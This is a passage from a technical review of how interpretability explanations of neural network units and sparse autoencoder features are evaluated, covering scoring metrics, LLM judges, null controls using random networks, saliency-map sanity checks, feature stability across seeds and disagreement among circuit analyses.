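The choice of inputs can also make a good metric fail. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of the real units when inputs were drawn uniformly at random, but for 60% when half of the inputs came from the unit's top activations, as in Bills's method. A small random sample rarely includes the inputs that a label wrongly covers, as with Huang's label "the years 2000 and 2001".

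Tests that use newly generated inputs have the opposite weakness of favouring labels that are too narrow. If a researcher asks a model to write sentences about bad weather and checks that they activate the unit, the test can't show what else activates it.

The researchers also compared the metrics on units whose correct labels they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but its score fell to 0.66 when half of the inputs came from the top activations. Units in a last layer have unusually clear meanings, so the order of the metrics might be different for units with less clear meanings.

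### Crowdsourced scores over all inputs

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a label's correlation over a whole dataset for $2.16 instead of about $600.

Most of the saving comes from choosing the images carefully. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, 180 randomly chosen images will probably not include it. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to guess which images contain the concept. They then oversampled the images that were likely to affect the correlation, and corrected for this by giving those images less weight. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample counted a tenth as much.

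They also had to account for mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose an image has a 5% chance of showing the concept before anyone rates it. If two out of three raters then say it does, a majority vote would count the concept as present. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that it is present is only about 15%, because two raters are more likely to be mistaken than a rare concept is to appear. If all three say yes, the probability rises to about 66%. The researchers used these probabilities instead of majority votes.

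They compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, which gave 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels. For each pair, three people rated each of 180 images, and the study cost $2,160. Linear Explanations did best, probably because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the full range of activations. Newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Linear Explanations also came first in an earlier version of the study, which used 90 images and two raters per pair.

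The best method's average correlation was only about 0.2, although mistakes by raters probably lowered the scores. A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Scores were much higher for some neurons, including one that seemed to respond only to mountain goats and ibex.

### What happens when the judge changes

The same unit can get very different scores from different judges. On the intruder task, Paulo and Belrose found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 27% accuracy, compared with 65% for people. A reader who saw only the small model's result might conclude that most of the features were meaningless.

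Stronger models ranked the features more like people did. Scores from four larger models correlated with the human scores at 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the small model. The larger models agreed even more closely with each other, at 0.85 to 0.91. This could mean that they share biases that people don't have. But chance also affected the human scores more, because they were based on only 10 to 20 prompts per feature, while each model's scores were based on 100.

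The choice of judge still matters with newer models. In Liu's 2026 study, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro disagreed on about a fifth of the pass-or-fail verdicts.

*Beyond Top Activations* allows a more detailed comparison, because the researchers combined the same human ratings with different starting assumptions. One version assumed a 5% chance that any image showed the concept. The others used an estimate from SigLIP or its successor, SigLIP 2. These are the average correlations for one of the two networks, a vision transformer:

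| Labelling method | Same 5% for every image | SigLIP's estimates | SigLIP 2's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.171 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| INVERT | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| MAIA | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.136 |

Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 raised every score slightly and did not change the ranking. Using either model's estimates instead of a fixed 5% had a much larger effect. The score of Linear Explanations more than doubled, and MAIA, an AI agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, rose from last place to third.

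The lead of Linear Explanations also depends on this choice. It was significantly ahead of CLIP-Dissect with SigLIP's estimates (p = 0.004) but not with the fixed 5% (p = 0.43). This study's version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its labels, so a score that relies partly on SigLIP may be biased towards it. But SigLIP's estimates also made the scores more accurate in a separate test on neurons with known labels, so the larger lead could be a real difference that noisy ratings had hidden. These results cannot rule out either possibility.

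Researchers who publish an automated score should name the judge and say whether it is related to the model that wrote the labels. Comparing two labelling methods is safer if the same judge scores both, but a judge can still favour one. Repeating the comparison with an unrelated judge would help reveal such a bias.

### What successful predictions leave open

A label can predict a unit's activations well without explaining what the network uses the unit for. For example, a "sentiment" label for Radford's sentiment neuron would have done well on a simulation test, although the network could detect sentiment almost as well without the neuron. As Paulo and Belrose point out, simulation measures only correlation. Some researchers therefore score a label by how well a model can use it to predict what happens to the output when they turn the unit up.

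A more demanding test is to replace units' real activations with those a language model predicts from their labels, then run the rest of the network. If the labels captured what matters about the units, the network should still work almost as well. Paulo and Belrose tried this in an earlier study and got mostly negative results. Even when predicted and real activations have a fairly good correlation for a single unit, the remaining errors may add up when the network uses thousands of predictions at once.

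A label can also predict poorly even when the network represents the concept. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, describe a problem in SAEs called feature absorption. For example, a feature might be active on words starting with S but not on "short", because a narrower feature for that word has taken over. The label "words starting with S" would then wrongly predict that the broader feature is active on "short". This error would result from how the SAE divided up the information, and would not mean that the network had failed to register the word's first letter. Random text might contain too few of these exceptions to affect the score much.

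A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. If a unit is active on 1% of excerpts, a judge that always answers "inactive" will get 99% of its answers right whenever someone repeats the test. Prediction scores can also be high for units in untrained networks, so a high score needs a comparison with them before it counts as evidence of something the network learned.

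## Comparing explanations with those of untrained networks and random data

A null control applies the same procedure where there is nothing learned to find. To make one for unit 2,417, a researcher could replace every weight in the language model with a random number, run the same text through it and label its units in the same way. If these labels are as good as the trained model's, label quality is not evidence that training produced what the labels describe.

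Suppose that 60% of the units in a trained network get a convincing label. If only 5% of the units in a random network do, convincing labels are good evidence of learning, but if 55% do, they are almost no evidence of it. Nobody can tell these cases apart by looking only at the trained network.

### Saliency maps from randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this logic to image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. After each step they redrew the saliency maps and measured how similar these were to the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network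 as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't be explaining what the latter learned about how images relate to labels.

The plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation and produces cleaner pictures, hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. An edge detector would also outline a cat's ears, so a map that highlights the ears may reflect the photograph rather than how the network recognises cats.

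A method called integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the image's pixel values, so its maps of a small bird still showed the bird's outline after several rounds of randomisation. But the pattern of which pixels counted for the decision and which counted against it broke down almost immediately, and the rank correlation that included this information fell to about zero. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

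*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests. For images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, which agrees with the original result.

### How a method can fail or pass for the wrong reason

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) disputes what the test shows about particular methods. It points out that two networks may have similar maps because the same map is right for both. In a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the digit is the only thing in each picture, so even a random network may respond mainly to it.

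They therefore designed tasks for which the right map would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. Their evidence is mostly sample maps judged by eye, but the contrast is easier to judge than usual because they knew which object mattered.

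Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would get an excellent score on the test. Methods score well if their maps change when the network's weights change, and two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common. The plain gradient is also noisy, which may partly explain why it did well.

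They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when the weights of the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, whether trained or random, so the lake should be unmarked in both maps. When they blurred parts of images to see which ones affected the network's decisions, guided backpropagation identified the influential parts better than the plain gradient did, despite failing the randomisation test.

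This argument about lower layers is strongest when only the upper layers are random. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps also stayed the same when Adebayo's team randomised the whole network. But the dispute shows that the result of a null control needs interpretation, since a method may fail because its maps reflect something the two networks share, or pass just because it is unstable. Neither group of critics rejects the original principle that an explanation of a network should depend on the network.

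### Sparse autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on SAE features. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from before training as well as after it. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers compared five versions of them:

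| Version | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the weights from before training began |
| Randomised | They redrew all weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and the matching output weights |
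| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave a token new random numbers every time it appeared |

The noise control removes any stable connection between a token and the numbers that represent it, so labels based on the text should fail. In the three random versions, the network has learned little or nothing, but it still receives the word "papers" as the same list of numbers every time.

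The researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, at every layer of the smaller models and every second or fourth layer of the larger ones. They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label in the fuzzing test to judge whether the highlighted tokens activated the feature. The score was the probability that it would rate a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing would score 0.5.

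In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. On several standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the trained and random versions were also closer to each other than either was to the noise control. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two model sizes tested.

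Heap and colleagues report that the gap between the trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew, with the random versions scoring relatively low at 70 million parameters. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A result from a small model may therefore not hold for a large one. However, Heap and colleagues' descriptions of the smallest Pythia model are not entirely consistent, because in the captions of its score plots they emphasise how similar the versions were.

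The title also overstates the results. Trained and random versions scored alike in many settings but not all, and the study used one family of models, one collection of text and one model for both labelling and judging. Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap's team suggest that language is different because individual words are rare and already carry meaning, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be as rare in the data.

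The researchers also trained a deliberately tiny SAE on the one-billion-parameter model. It reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its features got similar interpretability scores. The scores therefore did not distinguish a poor SAE from a better one, just as they had not distinguished an untrained model from a trained one.

### What the random networks' features responded to

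The paper's sample features help to explain the high scores. One feature in an untrained network was most active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. Another was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, equipment for practising medical procedures or running shoes. A feature in a randomised network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

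A feature that responds to one token is easy to describe and predict, even if the network does nothing useful with it. Some labels were still poor. For example, Llama described the "Stark" feature as responding to people or things with authority over something. That is about as wrong as saying that unit 2,417 detects bad weather when it responds to failed journeys.

To measure how far a feature depended on a single token, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activations across tokens. If pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i, then

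H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

gives the entropy in bits. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. Unit 2,417's three examples have activations of 9.1, 8.7 and 8.4 on three different words, which gives 1.58 bits.

Entropy distinguished the trained models from the random ones, which the interpretability scores had not done. In trained models it rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the noise control also had high entropy, with features that responded to a jumble of tokens. The trained models differed in having some features with both high entropy and a high score. These features responded to many tokens, yet a label could still predict which ones.

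The bad-weather example would pass this combined test more convincingly than the "papers" example. Heap's team present entropy as a preliminary measure, which seems right, because a network could learn something important about a single token, and a feature for several forms of one word would have high entropy without being abstract.

### Randomising the tool instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they set each feature's direction at random and kept it fixed during training. In another, they did the same with the weights that largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, they let the directions change during training but kept them close to their random starting points. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned the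 model's features, ordinary SAEs should score much better than these versions.

The paper reports that fully trained SAEs scored only slightly higher than partly random ones on automated interpretability, at 0.90 compared with 0.87. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit particular facts, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73.

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its directions could still learn a lot. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It could therefore still reach a similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated concept. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of the main model, Gemma 2 2B, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's interpretability scores came closest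 to those of the ordinary SAEs, although the other versions also scored high.

Other methods do much worse on random networks, as they should if they depend on training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE. None of 175 candidate features reached the required score of 0.75 in random versions of Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in a random Mistral model. A separate unsupervised search found one feature among 200 in the random Mistral model, and its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "installed", which have no obvious connection. The paper tested only one random version of each model, so the exact counts might change with another.

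### True labels that reveal nothing about training

One reply to these results is that the SAEs were working correctly. Text has structure before any network processes it, and a random network may preserve that structure. If so, "responds to the word *papers*" can be a faithful label for a feature in a random network.

Heap and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose a few active features out of many, listed in z, combine to produce a smaller list of numbers x = Dz, where D holds one direction per feature. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

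Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying by W changes only the directions of the features in z, so an SAE trained on Wx may find the same features as one trained on x. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, but in small simulations the structure appeared to remain after these steps.

The simulations also suggested that a random network might create some apparent structure as well as preserve structure already in its inputs. When the researchers passed structureless random numbers through a random network, the outputs could be represented by fewer active features than the inputs at the same accuracy. The paper does not establish which effect matters more in language models.

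If preservation is the main cause, high scores in random networks show that the scores can't support a claim about training, though the labels may still be true. To claim that unit 2,417 responds to weather words, a researcher needs to test that label's predictions on new text. Claiming that the network learned to group those words together also requires showing that random networks group them less well.

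### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to be related to the task. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If a scan contained 10,000 volumes with no real activity, a 5% significance threshold would still produce about 500 false positives.

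*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers face similar false positives, and that correcting for multiple tests removes only the easiest ones. The harder cases are results that are much better than guessing but no better than the same analysis of a random network. The paper proposes running the full analysis on many null networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1),

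where B is the number of null networks. If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper demonstrates the test with probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence that the network represents the property. Each comparison used 100 random networks:

| Property | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
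|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | Large improvement | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| The coordinates of a place, from its name | Pythia 160M | Much better, even at the input | Significantly better by the final layers |

Despite these results, most of BERT's layers may still contain information about parts of speech. The word "the" is an article wherever it appears, so a probe can learn to label it from any network that passes on the word's identity. Guessing is the wrong comparison for a claim about what BERT computes, because a probe can beat guessing using information already in the input.

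In the test with place names, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after random layers had processed them. The trained layers did better than the random ones, which is evidence that they helped represent location. But a researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have credited it with much of the information that was already in the embeddings.

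The sentiment result is weaker evidence that trained BERT has no advantage over the random networks. Its measured advantage grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have detected it. The number of random networks matters too. A researcher who tests all 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, needs a p-value of at most 0.0042. That requires at least 239 random networks, because with 100 the p-value can't fall below 0.0099.

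An explanation must score better than those of the null networks, but that isn't enough, because different explanations can pass this test. Suppose a network has an input of 0 or 1, two units A and B that both copy it, and an output of 1 if either unit is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does one containing only B, so both would easily score better than explanations of random networks. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 turns the output on, which the circuit containing only B can't predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. According to the paper, this lack of a unique answer is a deeper problem than false positives.

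The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. It also notes that some null controls are easy to run, such as shuffling the labels that a probe has to predict or randomising one part of a network. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) requires null controls for its method of reading neurons. Researchers have to run nine checks for each model and set of test prompts, two of which are null checks. If either null check fails, they should not interpret the neurons at all. Failing any of the other seven only limits what the results can show.

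### Hiding the real figure among null figures

The tests above compare scores, but readers usually judge an example explanation by looking at it. The lineup protocol, from statistics, is a null control for such visual judgments. A program hides the real picture among 19 null pictures, made in the same way from data without the pattern of interest. Observers who have not seen the real picture then choose the one that looks most different from the rest.

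If the real picture is no different from the others, an observer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it. When five observers choose independently, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

Three correct choices out of five are therefore strong evidence that the real picture differs from the null ones. Two out of five would give a probability of about 0.023, and one out of five about 0.23.

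The observers' choices have to be independent, which requires more than keeping the observers from talking to each other. If all five see the same 20 pictures, one picture may stand out to everybody by accident. In the extreme case, all five always choose the same picture, and the chance that it is the real one is 0.05 rather than 0.0012. Giving each observer a different set of null pictures reduces this problem.

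For unit 2,417, each picture could show three sentences with the most active word in bold. What a correct choice means depends on where the other 19 sets of sentences come from:

| Source of the null pictures | What correct choices would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sentences drawn at random | The unit's top examples have more in common than random sentences do |
| Top examples for random directions in the same network | The unit differs from an arbitrary mixture of neurons |
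| Top examples for units in random networks | Training made a visible difference |
| Top examples for other units in the same network | The unit is unusual for its network |

Judging by Bolukbasi's results, the first lineup would be easy to pass. The second would be much harder, because random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. In the third, observers might see 19 sets that each repeat one word, like "papers", and one with "storm", "snow" and "fog". They would probably choose correctly, even though all 20 sets might get equally high automated scores. In the fourth, if the authors had presented the unit as typical, a correct choice would suggest that it isn't.

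Researchers do not always intend a random network as a strict statistical null. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of human brain activity, instead calls its random-weight models a matched reference. Comparing the trained models with them shows how much training adds to what the architecture, tokenization and fitted prediction step already provide. A null made by shuffling the data would test a different claim.

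The null pictures also have to go through the same selection as the real one. If the real picture shows unit 2,417 because it was the clearest of 1,000 units, each null picture should show the clearest of 1,000 units from a random network. Comparing the clearest trained unit with typical units from random networks would mostly measure the effect of hand-picking.

No published interpretability study appears to use the lineup protocol. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test also involves finding the odd one out among five excerpts, but it tests whether one feature has a recognisable pattern, not whether a figure looks different from null figures. Anthropic's blinded comparison of features and neurons was closer to a lineup, although its rater scored the examples separately. A lineup would need few new tools, since the code that produces a figure for a trained network can usually produce one for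 a random network too.

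## Whether a second run or a second analyst reaches the same explanation

Suppose unit 2,417 is an SAE feature, and a second researcher retrains the SAE on the same activations with a different random seed. The new SAE numbers its features differently, so the researcher first has to find which new feature, if any, corresponds to unit 2,417.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

Researchers usually compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions, and count two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7. The table below compares three old features with three new ones, using made-up numbers.

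| | New A | New B | New C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Old 2 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Old 3 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

If we match each old feature to its nearest counterpart, all three recur, but features 1 and 3 both match B. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C, for a total of 2.11. Feature 3 and C have a similarity of just 0.30, so only two of the three features recur.

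Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired SAE features one-to-one twice, once using encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once using decoder weights, which give its direction in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

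Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, so some matches could be accidental. As a null control, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated all of one SAE's directions together at random, which preserves the angles between them but destroys any correspondence with the other SAE. No feature then reached 0.7. In the real comparison, matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

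### How many features recur

Later studies have mostly found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose did. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other 95.

| Study | Model | Features in each SAE | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% in one other run |
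| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% in one other run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% in one other run, on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | 64% in both of two other runs |

The pairing rule does not explain the differences, because Gerasimov's team got nearly the same matches when they switched to one-to-one pairing. But Gerasimov's and Lim's teams compared only decoder weights, a weaker requirement, and the studies also used different models and layers. Within each of the three studies, every run used the same text in the same order. A second researcher with different text would probably recover fewer features.

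The share of features that recur across runs also depends on the size of the SAE. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the SAE had 512 features, 87.0% when it had 4,096 and 54.5% when it had 32,768. The number of matched features still rose, from 470 in the smallest SAE to 17,856 in the largest.

The largest of those SAEs also used 64 features at a time instead of 32, which may explain part of the drop. Many recent SAEs use a design called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features for each token instead of penalizing activity. In Lim's experiment, the share of features that recurred in all three runs fell from 64% to 56% when k rose from 64 to 128. It was 3% when k was 256, though most features in those SAEs were rarely or never active.

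SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty (λ‖z‖₁) are more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the features in L1 SAEs recurred in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. However, L1 SAEs reconstruct the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance compared with 89% for TopK.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that the field has been too pessimistic and that consistency should be an essential test of any SAE. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model, which is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that recur. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would not count as recurring under the usual test.

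In the synthetic data, TopK SAEs recovered the true features much better than SAEs with the older penalty (0.97 compared with 0.63). The ranking for stability on language models was the reverse. The synthetic test was an ideal case because the SAE had exactly as many features as the data and the correct value of k, and nobody knows either number for a real language model.

A repeat run with less data can perform about as well and still find different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. At both sizes, the SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as the reference, and automated interpretability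 scores were sometimes higher with less data.

Some of the apparent stability of SAEs comes from starting them with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the company's public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed, so features may match across the collection partly because they had the same starting point. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes the same criticism of archetypal SAEs, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy for instability.

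### Which features recur

The features that fail to recur in GPT-2 are mostly rare and minor. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Switching off unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many.

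The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone which group a feature came from 88% of the time. A feature labelled "bad weather" would therefore be more likely to recur than one whose label describes a fragment of a word.

But some features with good labels do not recur. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. Its counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose selected this example because the first label scored well and the second badly, so it shows only that such cases exist. On average, features that recurred in more runs had better labels.

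When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, although labels could still score highly. Finding a feature again in a second SAE is therefore better evidence that it reflects something the model learned than a higher label score is.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Of their six measurements, the most informative was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The researchers left out features that recurred in some runs but not others, which would probably be the hardest to predict.

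Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. They also advise describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition instead of as the model's true features.

### Why several explanations can fit equally well

Two SAEs can learn different features from the same layer without either being wrong. Suppose a layer represents each word with two numbers. The first SAE has one feature for each number, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), while the second has C = (1, 1) and D = (1, −1).

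| Word | Layer's numbers | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | (3, 1) | 3A + 1B | 2C + 1D |
| strike | (2, 0) | 2A | 1C + 1D |
| fog | (4, 4) | 4A + 4B | 4C |

Both SAEs reconstruct every word perfectly, and each uses five feature activations in total. But feature B is active on "storm" and "fog", so a researcher might label it "bad weather", while feature D is active on "storm" and "strike", so they might label it "things that close ports". The example explanations would look quite different, and the reconstructions give no reason to prefer either.

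The older penalty would break this tie, because it adds up how strongly the features are active. With directions scaled to length 1, the total is 14 for the first SAE and about 12.7 for the second. This may be one reason why SAEs with the penalty are more stable, though different runs can agree on an explanation that is wrong.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on a larger scale, with 100 invented features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. They added up eight features at a time to make artificial activations, then trained SAEs on them from different seeds. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

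In GPT-2, the unstable features from two SAEs also occupied roughly the same region of activation space. A claim about the region could therefore be repeatable even when a claim about one feature is not. However, the region was much less confined than the plane in the simulation. It effectively spanned about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

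*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, also found that a broader result could be stable even when the features were not. SAE features from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. But when the researchers retrained the physics network itself, the causally important features stayed about as concentrated as before, by the study's measure.

A behaviour can also have several equally good circuits, as in the small network whose two units copied the same input. Méloux and colleagues argued at a 2025 conference that more than one explanation of a behaviour can meet the field's own criteria, and Mahale (2026) builds on their work in *Explanation Multiplicity*.

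### How the test affects a circuit's score

To check whether a circuit is faithful, researchers usually remove everything outside it and measure how well the remaining network does the task. They have to replace the removed signals with something, such as zeros or the average signal over many prompts.

Suppose a model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one. The circuit supplies 3 of those points, and a component outside it adds the other 2 on every prompt. If the researcher replaces that component's signal with zero, the margin falls to 3 and the circuit scores 60%. If the researcher replaces it with the component's average signal instead, the margin stays at 5 and the circuit scores 100%.

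According to Mahale, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method, and concluded that the scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

### One behaviour analysed thousands of times

Mahale extended this from one kind of choice to seven and asked how often two reasonable analysts would reach the same conclusion. The study used GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model should, for example, complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

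Each analysis selected a circuit from the model's 32,491 connections. The choices included how to rank the connections, what to replace removed signals with, how to measure the circuit's performance, and what threshold to set. The prompt wording and the random sample of prompts also varied. Mahale took every option from published code and planned 18,480 combinations.

One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short statement of which layers were most involved and how widely the circuit was spread, such as "early layers, distributed".

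The statements imitate what a company might have to file under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation about the general logic of high-risk AI systems. Mahale reasons that such a filing is worth little if a second competent analyst would file an incompatible one.

Mahale used two measures of agreement. The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, chosen at random, give different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that give statement c, then

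F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The modal share is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. Suppose that, of ten analyses, five give one statement, three give a second and two give a third. The flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or 0.69, and the modal share is 5 / 10, or 0.5.

In Mahale's study, the flip rate was 73.2%. It would have been about 89% if the nine different statements had been equally common. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) contradicted it by placing the behaviour mainly in the late layers.

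No single choice accounted for the disagreement. The flip rate was still 59% when two analyses used the same performance measure, and 70% or more when they shared any other single choice. Using the same random sample of prompts had almost no effect, so a researcher who only reran the analysis with new samples would have seen very little of the disagreement.

Mahale proposes a filing criterion based on the modal share. Whoever makes a claim lists the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, fixes a rule for turning circuits into statements, and runs all the combinations. The claim may be filed at tolerance α only if

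modal share ≥ 1 − α.

At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of analyses must agree. The study falls short of this, with 41.1% agreement. Even the simplest form of the statement, which had only two possible versions, falls short, with 73% of analyses reaching the more common one.

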